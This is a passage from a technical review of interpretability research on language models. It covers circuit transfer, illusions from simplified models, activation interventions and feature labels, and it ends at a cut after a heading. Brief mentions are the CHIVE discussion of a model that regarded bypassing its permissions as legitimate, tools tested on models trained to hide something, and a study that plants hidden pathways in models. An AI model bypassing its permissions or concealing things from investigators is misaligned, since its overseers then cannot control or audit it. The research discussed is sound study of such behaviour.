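Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B shows one of the largest shortfalls, on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes. When the prompt asks about the last box, the circuit found on such prompts scores 0.93, while the circuit found on prompts about the first box scores 0.27. The last-box circuit shows no shortfall on first-box prompts, where it scores 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit in the paper's full results. (The paper's text gives the first-box circuit's score on these prompts as 0.93.)

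Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) give an independent reason to expect variety in entity binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, they propose that models retrieve the object in three ways: by the position of its group in the list, by the name of the box, and by a pointer that leads directly to the object. A circuit found on prompts about one position could easily miss some of these mechanisms, although Rai and colleagues did not check which of the three their circuits contain.

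The 86 one-way transfers are weak evidence for separate mechanisms. As Rai and colleagues point out, one variant's mechanism might include the other's, or the two might partly overlap. One of the circuits might also just be poor. For example, the Qwen circuit found on three-box prompts scores 0.44 on eight-box prompts, where the eight-box circuit scores 1.06. This counts as a failed transfer, but the three-box circuit does no better on its own prompts, where it scores 0.41. The totals also mostly describe one task, because entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs.

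The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence. Three of them, one in each model, compare IOI with ordinary names to IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The other four pairs are an IOI pair in Llama and three entity-binding pairs that all involve the last box.

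Even here, some of the failures are narrow. In one direction of a Qwen pair, the score was 0.92 instead of 0.98, a gap barely larger than the noise floor of about five points. The noise floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts, not for the possibility that a different sample of prompts for finding the circuit would have given a different circuit.

### Grouping the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose *data-driven circuit discovery*, which first sorts the examples into groups and then finds one circuit per group. To form the groups, they record which connections carry 99% of the total score for each example, compress that record to 20 numbers, and cluster the examples with similar records.

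On mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. Clustering also did fairly well on the seven pairs of variants. All of the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% under random grouping. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, and in a fifth they did so weakly. Circuits from random groups covered different variants in two of the seven.

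For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. In these within-task experiments, the researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which an analyst with unlabelled data would not know. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, which seems right. They also leave open how to assign a new input to a cluster, so an analyst with a good set of circuits might not know which one applies to that input.

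### Different circuits that do the same computation

Makou and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their copying task, the prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model should then produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the models' training data and matched the bands for word length. A control condition mixed all four bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

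Much of the variation that made the circuits look specialised also appeared when the researchers reran the method. The share of selected connections that appeared in all five conditions was 74% in the smallest model and 27% in the largest, and circuits for rarer words were somewhat larger in every model but the smallest. But in the largest model, two circuits for the same band had an overlap of 0.385 (the connections they share, divided by all connections in either), close to the 0.366 for circuits for different bands.

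In a more important, functional test, Makou and colleagues started from the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. If the added connections served rare words specifically, they should help mainly on rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. This ratio was 81% in the smallest model and at least 93% in the rest.

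The connections common to all five conditions were not enough on their own, and in the largest model they recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But adding every connection that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in all models except the smallest. The researchers call this pattern *phantom specialization* and explain it by redundancy. If either of two routes would work, small differences between inputs can determine which one ACDC keeps.

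They also replaced the model's internal state at the end of one prompt with its state from another prompt, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. All but the smallest model did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The swap worked best near the end of the network, where the state may already contain the answer, so this is stronger evidence that the model represents answers from different bands in the same way than that it finds them in the same way.

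Coarse scoring, which keeps all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, would have hidden much of this. In the largest model, it raises the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions from about 12% to about 97%. A very incomplete circuit then looks almost complete, and a successful transfer is little evidence about the connections the method selected.

### Could the test have found a difference?

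Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but not table lookup, and disabling the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew, before looking for any circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

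The method found the difference in all six. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule. The test therefore doesn't always come out negative, so that can't explain the negative result for word frequency. But copying and table lookup are about as different as two mechanisms can be, and the researchers say the control does not show that the test would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

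The study has other limits, most of which its authors state. It covers one family of models and one kind of variation. A second task, making a verb agree with its subject, gave similar results, but they ran fewer tests on it. The copying test could reliably detect a band-specific advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits also treat a connection as the same at every position in the text, and they don't distinguish features inside a component.

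Some differences between bands remained. The added connections helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than they helped the others. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ablated with zeros, but doing so also left the larger models close to chance. The models also settled on frequent words earlier, 61% to 72% of the way through their layers, compared with 78% to 90% for rare words.

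### Why both results can hold

Makou and colleagues changed which words filled the prompt and kept the rule, template and positions fixed, while Rai and colleagues changed things that could plausibly affect how a model solves the task, such as how many people it has to keep track of. Even their switch from names to letters changes more than vocabulary, because the prompt then ends in "Person" and the model has to supply only the letter. The studies agree where they are most similar. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

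Makou and colleagues measured success by counting right answers, while Rai and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference the circuit preserved. A circuit that preserves 60% of the logit difference may still give the right answer every time, so counting right answers might miss some failures that show up in the logit difference.

One-way transfer can also occur without a second mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for the two bands of rarer words reached 92% accuracy on the two more frequent bands, but circuits for the frequent bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That explanation doesn't directly apply to the circuits of Rai and colleagues, who fixed the size at 5%, but it is another reason to rely mainly on the seven cases where their circuits failed to transfer in either direction.

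### The same heads with different signals

Circuits can also differ in ways that a list of connections does not show. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt, so they never average over examples. Their method looks at why an attention head attends from one token to another. Before normalisation, the head's score for attending from token $d$ to token $s$ is

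$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s) ,$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens and $\Omega$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term in the sum works like a channel. It raises the score when the vector at $d$ extends along $u_k$ and the vector at $s$ extends along $v_k$. The method removes what earlier components wrote into these channels, most important contributions first, until the head stops attending to the token. It then repeats the process for the earlier attention heads it has identified.

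Franco and colleagues applied this to IOI prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The circuits formed clear families. GPT-2 small had two, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. Pythia 160M had smaller families that depended on the wording.

The two GPT-2 families share many heads, including one of the name movers, but that name mover receives very different signals in each. When the prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to the marked name. When the recipient comes first, the name mover lacks this cue and relies on vaguer ones about repeated structure. If this is right, GPT-2 small handles one name order partly through a positional shortcut that the three-step account of IOI does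 not include. However, the descriptions of the signals were generated automatically, and a language model also judged how well they fit, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

They did not test whether the circuits transfer, but Rai and colleagues did, using the same two name orders in GPT-2 small. The circuit found on prompts with the recipient second scores 0.55 on prompts with the recipient first, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. The recipient-first circuit scores only 0.52 on recipient-second prompts, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on them. The transfer is again one-way, so it doesn't settle whether there are two mechanisms.

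A transfer test on connections can also miss a difference in mechanism. If two groups of prompts use the same connections to carry different signals, the circuit found for each group will work on the other even though the computations differ. Two different circuits can also do the same computation.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

Arithmetic is a more extreme case, in which the variation is inside the components. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They found an arithmetic circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 on prompts the model answers correctly. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the feed-forward blocks produce the answer.

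Inside those blocks, they found neurons that each follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this favours the correct answer, 158, along with 30 other numbers. Other neurons respond to remainders (such as an even first number), to patterns of digits, or to two equal numbers.

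An invented example shows how such rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one group of neurons raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another raises the logits of results that end in 8, and a third raises the logits of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two groups both raise the logits of 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. All three groups raise its logit, so it ends up with the highest one, even though no neuron computed the subtraction.

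Each rule covers only some inputs. For example, a rule for results between 150 and 180 would cover about 9% of subtractions if both numbers range from 0 to 300 and the result isn't negative. To test whether each rule matters on the prompts it covers, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The model still answered most of the covered prompts correctly, partly because several other rules also apply to each of them.

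Knowing the rules doesn't tell an analyst which prompts the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found that the prompts it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but that these neurons added somewhat less to the logit of the right answer. They had expected the wrong answers to come from prompts that few rules cover. The rule labels are also approximate. A neuron got a label if its strongest prompts included at least 60% of the prompts that the rule covers, so it may respond weakly to many of the rest.

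Whether this counts as one mechanism or many depends on the level of description. All four operations use the same circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks, but about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, and Nikankin and colleagues treat the operations as four circuits. The level of description may be one reason Rai and colleagues found no two-way failures for addition, since their circuits contain whole feed-forward blocks and therefore include every rule in those blocks.

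### Telling a different circuit from a different mechanism

To test this convincingly, researchers would first find several circuits of the same size for each of two groups of inputs, A and B, using a fresh sample of prompts each time. This would show how much the circuits and their scores vary within a group. They would then run the A circuits on B and the B circuits on A, keeping only the selected connections. If both groups use the same mechanism, the swapped circuits should score about as well as each group's own. If the mechanisms differ, the swapped circuits should score worse on both groups, by clearly more than scores vary between repeated runs.

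A circuit can fail this test simply because it is a poor one, so the next step would be to return to the intact model. If A and B use separate mechanisms, disabling the parts specific to A should damage the model's answers on A but not on B, and disabling the parts specific to B should do the reverse. Makou and colleagues used this check on whole groups of components in their two-rule models. A positive result is strong evidence for separate mechanisms, but a negative result is harder to interpret because a backup route may take over when researchers disable the main one.

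Where both groups of prompts use the same components, researchers would also need to swap signals between the groups. In GPT-2 small, for example, they could take the signal that the shared name mover head receives on a prompt where the recipient is named second and insert it into a prompt where the recipient is named first. If the head then attended to the second name, which would be wrong in that prompt, the signal would mean "the second name" rather than "the recipient". The labels reported by Franco and colleagues predict this outcome. If the head still attended to the recipient, the two signals would probably be different encodings of the same information.

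## Explanations tested on data they were not built from

Swapping circuits between two groups of prompts tests an explanation on inputs that are only slightly new. A deployed model will also receive inputs unlike anything its analysts tried. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat correct predictions about unseen data as a central test of any scientific theory, and observe that AI researchers rarely make such predictions. The few studies that make them have had mixed results.

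### What a simplification can leave out

Researchers often simplify a model's activations before interpreting them. A common tool is *singular value decomposition* (SVD). Given activation vectors from a sample of inputs, it finds the direction along which they extend furthest on average, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the columns of $V_k$ are the first $k$ directions, the simplified version of an activation $h$ is

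$$\hat h = V_k V_k^\top h .$$

No other projection onto $k$ directions has a smaller average squared error on the sample. Outside the sample there is no such guarantee.

Suppose a model computes two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and answers "yes" if $u + 20v$ is positive. On every input in the sample, $(u, v)$ is either $(10, 1)$ or $(-10, -1)$. A simplified model that first projects $(u, v)$ onto the line through these two points leaves both unchanged, so it gives the model's answer on the whole sample. Then a new input produces $(10, -1)$. The model's total is $10 - 20 = -10$, so it answers "no". The simplified model projects $(10, -1)$ to about $(9.8, 0.98)$, gets a total of 29.4, and answers "yes".

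A broader sample doesn't necessarily help. If one input in a hundred had $u$ and $v$ with opposite signs, the best single direction would hardly change. It would keep 99.96% of the variance and still give the wrong answer on all the opposite-sign inputs. SVD ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which can be very different from how much they affect the output.

### Simplified models of bracket matching

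Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this effect in small transformers they trained on balanced brackets. The strings use 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After "( [ ] { }", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")", so the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models have two layers. The first seems to compute the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer's attention head then seems to attend to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

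The researchers tested the models on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, in three kinds of sentence:

- *Seen structures* have the same pattern of opening and closing as some training sentence, but with different bracket types. The models were perfect on these.
- *Unseen structures* have new patterns. The models were nearly perfect.
- *Unseen depths* come from a language that nests up to 20 deep. The models were right about 75% of the time.

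They then simplified the second-layer head. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and attends most to the positions that match best. One simplification used SVD to keep only a few directions of the keys and queries. Another clustered the keys and queries and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. Both used 1,000 training sentences to find the directions or clusters. The last simplification, *one-hot attention*, puts all the head's attention on the best-matching position and needs no data.

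With only four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD version made the same prediction as the original on almost 100% of the seen structures. On unseen structures, the original generalised almost perfectly, but the SVD version often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. The simplified heads tended to attend to a position an even number of steps away from the right one. Matching brackets are always an odd number of positions apart, so whether a depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. The simplification kept this coarse feature but lost some precision about depth.

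So many bracket patterns are possible that almost every new sentence from the training source has an unseen one. Friedman and colleagues also tested a fresh sample of these sentences, and the results were nearly identical to those on long sentences with unseen structures. The seen structures are all short, with at most 30 brackets. So the simplified model does badly on ordinary new sentences, and its near-perfect match comes from an unusually easy test set.

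One-hot attention matched the original model well on seen and unseen structures, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. The original head often attends most to the right bracket but also spreads some attention over others, which can make the answer wrong. An analyst who relied on the one-hot version would therefore overestimate how well the model handles deep nesting. More data could not fix this, because the one-hot simplification is not fitted to data.

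### The same gap in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD experiment on four-layer models that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When they simplified one head at a time, the simplified models consistently matched the originals better on Java than on the other languages.

The gap was largest where the model has to pick out a particular earlier item, such as when it closes a bracket or repeats a name from earlier in the function. One head seems to copy repeated words. Reducing it to 16 dimensions cut agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which the model can mostly predict from nearby text.

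Some changes of data caused no gap. The simplified models did no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because the surrounding text in real code also hints at which bracket comes next. In a separate task of translating instructions into commands, the model had seen a verb only on its own during training. Longer instructions containing that verb caused no gap, while longer outputs caused a small one. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

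### Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from familiar data

A simplified model can at least be run on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of predicting what a model would do on unfamiliar data by looking only at its attention on familiar data.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as valid or invalid, using data that fits two rules. Under the *counting* rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The *nesting* rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. The training data has no strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", so a model can score perfectly with either. All 270 models reached at least 99% on strings like those in training. They were then tested on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting.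 Some models accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected most of them.

Eighteen one-layer models instead accepted any badly nested string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabeled half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If they are right, a mechanism with no visible effect on any familiar input can determine the answer on unfamiliar ones.

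To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked for attention heads that are sensitive to nesting. At the end of the string, such a head separates positions where the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets from all other positions. It must do this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. Of the models that rejected most of them, 68% had such a head.

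The 96% is less impressive than it looks, since two-layer models tend towards the nesting rule anyway. The AUROC is a better measure. It is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Prediction based on | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
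|---|---|---|
| Nesting-sensitive head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If models with the same settings are available for comparison, looking only at the settings works better. The internals help when the settings are new.

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will start with "Doesn't". On familiar sentences, 59 of the models had a head that attends to the main auxiliary. Of these, 76% handled the unfamiliar sentences correctly, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. About 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, were therefore correct overall, so finding the head in a model raises its estimated chance of being correct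 only from 67% to 76%. Not finding it is more informative, because only about 40% of the models without it were correct.

### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

The nesting-sensitive heads turned out to be poor explanations of how the models follow the nesting rule. Most of them attend to the violations if the string ends in one, and to the other positions if it doesn't. When Li and colleagues forced every head in a model to attend equally to all positions, models with these heads became better at rejecting badly nested strings. The heads are a sign that a model follows the nesting rule, but they make it worse at following the rule. Heads that always attend to violations do help models follow the rule, and removing their attention patterns made models worse at it.

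The heads' behaviour also changed with the data. On badly nested strings, a quarter of the heads of the common type switched to attending to violations, although none of these strings ends in a violation. Forcing equal attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A circuit found by ablation on familiar inputs may therefore leave out heads that matter on other inputs.

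Li and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's behaviour on new data is a worthwhile goal even when the predictor doesn't cause that behaviour. That seems right, but their method relied on knowing the two candidate rules in advance and on checking their idea against hundreds of similar models whose behaviour they had measured. Someone studying a single large model has neither advantage. Still, the study shows that activations on familiar data can contain information about behaviour that no familiar input would reveal.

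### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a large test of this kind on ordinary language models. Their system, CHIVE, searches responses to real user prompts for surprising behaviour, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

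CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit will change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigating model chose to try. A second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original transcript and estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

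To test interpretability tools, the researchers let this predictor query the target model's activations up to five times per claim. It used one of three tools:

- an SAE, with a written label for each active latent;
- a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words;
- an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, with predictors from any of the three companies. This was still true after the researchers had another model optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

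The tools affected individual answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the `randomNum` case, the natural-language autoencoder's description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases the output was unhelpful or misleading. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, which the predictor could already see in the transcript. But a language model that checked the descriptions found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

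This result covers only tools that read activations. The researchers excluded methods that change activations because those come close to running the experiment itself, so they did not test whether circuits would have helped. They also filtered out behaviours that seemed to change for no clear reason, such as a story's heroine being called Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial edit, though including them did not change the conclusion. A tool may still be accurate even if it adds nothing beyond the transcript.

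All three tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide something and asked an investigator to find it. Such training may leave unusually clear traces. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and Karvonen and colleagues discuss the consequences for these reports. A statement that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive unless an experiment supports them.

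Training the target models to predict the effects of edits worked better. After training on CHIVE's experiments, two Qwen models became substantially better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training included no such hints. The improvement may not involve any access to their own internal states.

### When the test itself is out of distribution

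Experiments that change activations have a different weakness. They can put the model into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If a model's activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre. In experiments with language models, they found that several common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, move activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can be misleading if the new state triggers a computation that the model doesn't normally perform.

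Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how this can happen when researchers swap a single direction between two prompts. If $a$ is the activation on the current prompt, $b$ is the activation on another prompt, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

$$a' = a + (v^\top b - v^\top a)\,v .$$

Even if the swap changes the output as expected, the model may not use $v$ to represent what differs between the prompts.

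Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. On real inputs, the signal travels through the third value. The first is *disconnected*, because the output ignores it, and the second is *dormant*, because it is always zero. Suppose the network runs on 1 and we swap in values from a run on 5. Swapping the third value alone gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two values gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and also an output of 5. This second swap takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value and adds half of it to the dormant one, so it produces the correct output through a route that the network never uses on real inputs.

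### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the IOI task. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose swap has a chosen effect, in this case making GPT-2 small behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. Within one layer, they searched both the residual stream, which carries information about the order of the names, and the feed-forward block, which plays almost no part in the known circuit. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

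| What they swapped | Residual stream | Feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 123.6% | −8% |
| The direction DAS found | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 13.5% |

In the feed-forward block, swapping one direction had a large effect even though swapping everything had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the block's output. They still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked.

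### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part. They show this with the toy network's third value, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true route. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. In their calculation, swapping from 5 into 1 along the remaining direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the true route looks like an illusion.

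That number depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, because this network's output depends on only one direction. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, and Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable there. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the block's output can vary in hundreds of directions.

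Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. Swaps along the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a swap can remove half of a tiny preference while barely changing the probabilities. That is true, but GPT-2 small's preference on IOI is strong, with odds of about 33 to 1 for a typical logit difference, so removing nearly half of it is a real effect.

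They have a stronger case on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may only force one particular answer.

### What the dispute leaves standing

The two sides agree on the arithmetic and largely on the IOI measurements. Both locate the information about name order in the residual stream and find that the feed-forward block contributes little. A successful swap therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the model uses it on real inputs. That control may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model, but explaining the model's own computation requires further evidence, such as a similar effect from swapping the whole component.

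*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied how often hidden routes mislead researchers in practice by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. It found that an optimiser, such as the one in DAS, will often use a hidden pathway if there is one. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successful swaps worked mainly through the planted pathways when these involved unusual activity in individual neurons. On a task of matching verbs to subjects, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of pathway.

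Measuring how unusual the swapped activation looked did not reliably expose swaps that worked through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, these swaps were typically closer to natural activations than genuine swaps were. A better check was to hold every later neuron within its normal range and see whether the effect disappeared.

Liu and Chen then applied this check to the original models, which had no planted pathways. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their normal range. They also tried to provoke the problem by barring DAS from the direction it had first found and from the main direction of variance. In the largest Pythia model they tested, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes failed the check. This supports the view of Wu and colleagues that models spread real information over many directions.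 But in Qwen2.5 7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task failed the check, which makes them candidates for the effect Makelov and colleagues described.

With planted pathways, the check caught 80% to 94% of the misleading swaps when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The low rates in the original models are therefore almost no evidence about hidden pathways of the second kind.

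## Features whose labels fit only some of the inputs that activate them

Even when a model uses a direction in its activations, people still have to describe what the direction represents. A label such as "starts with the letter S" is an explanation that predicts which inputs will activate a neuron or latent. The latent may be active on inputs that don't fit the label, or inactive on inputs that do. *Precision* is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, and *recall* is the share of fitting inputs that activate the latent. Researchers usually write the label after reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly. This gives them some idea of precision at high activations, but little idea of precision at low ones and none of recall.

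### Three features in two dimensions

Single neurons are especially hard to label. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Superposition can produce such neurons, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features with strengths $f_1, f_2, f_3 \ge 0$. It gives each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. With the first direction along the first neuron's axis, the activations of the two neurons are

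$$h = \left(f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3,\;\; 0.87 f_2 - 0.87 f_3\right).$$

The first neuron depends on all three features and the second on two of them, so neither has a simple label. A later layer can still recover the features by measuring how far $h$ extends along each of the three directions and replacing negative results with zero:

| Actual strengths | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|
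| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two equally strong features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and it misses a weak feature when a strong one is also active. A better decoder could recover any pair, but three equally strong features cancel out, which makes them indistinguishable from no active features.

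If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them. If each is present on 30% of inputs, that share rises to 33%. But if the first two features always occur together, the simple decoder is wrong every time they occur, even if each is present on only 1% of inputs. Interference is therefore harmless on typical inputs and worst on unusual combinations of features.

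A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that is either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.82. If it turns on for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the loss is only 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Examples like this persuaded them that training models without superposition would not be enough to get neurons with single meanings, so they turned to SAEs.

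### Labels that change with the dataset

A neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if all the test sentences come from the same source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from the website Quora, to dated historical events when they came from Wikipedia, and to people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase when they came from novels.

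Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. They found patterns in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but both rates are far above 14%. A convincing pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron is a more meaningful unit than a random direction.

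Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near each other and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the group of sentences at the far end differs between datasets. In most comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of a neuron's ten strongest activations did not overlap, so the strongest examples in one dataset can be fairly weak compared with those in another.

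Some directions have a consistent meaning. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, but only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing every label on several datasets, which would show that a label like "song meanings" fits only some of the inputs.

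### Strong and weak activations

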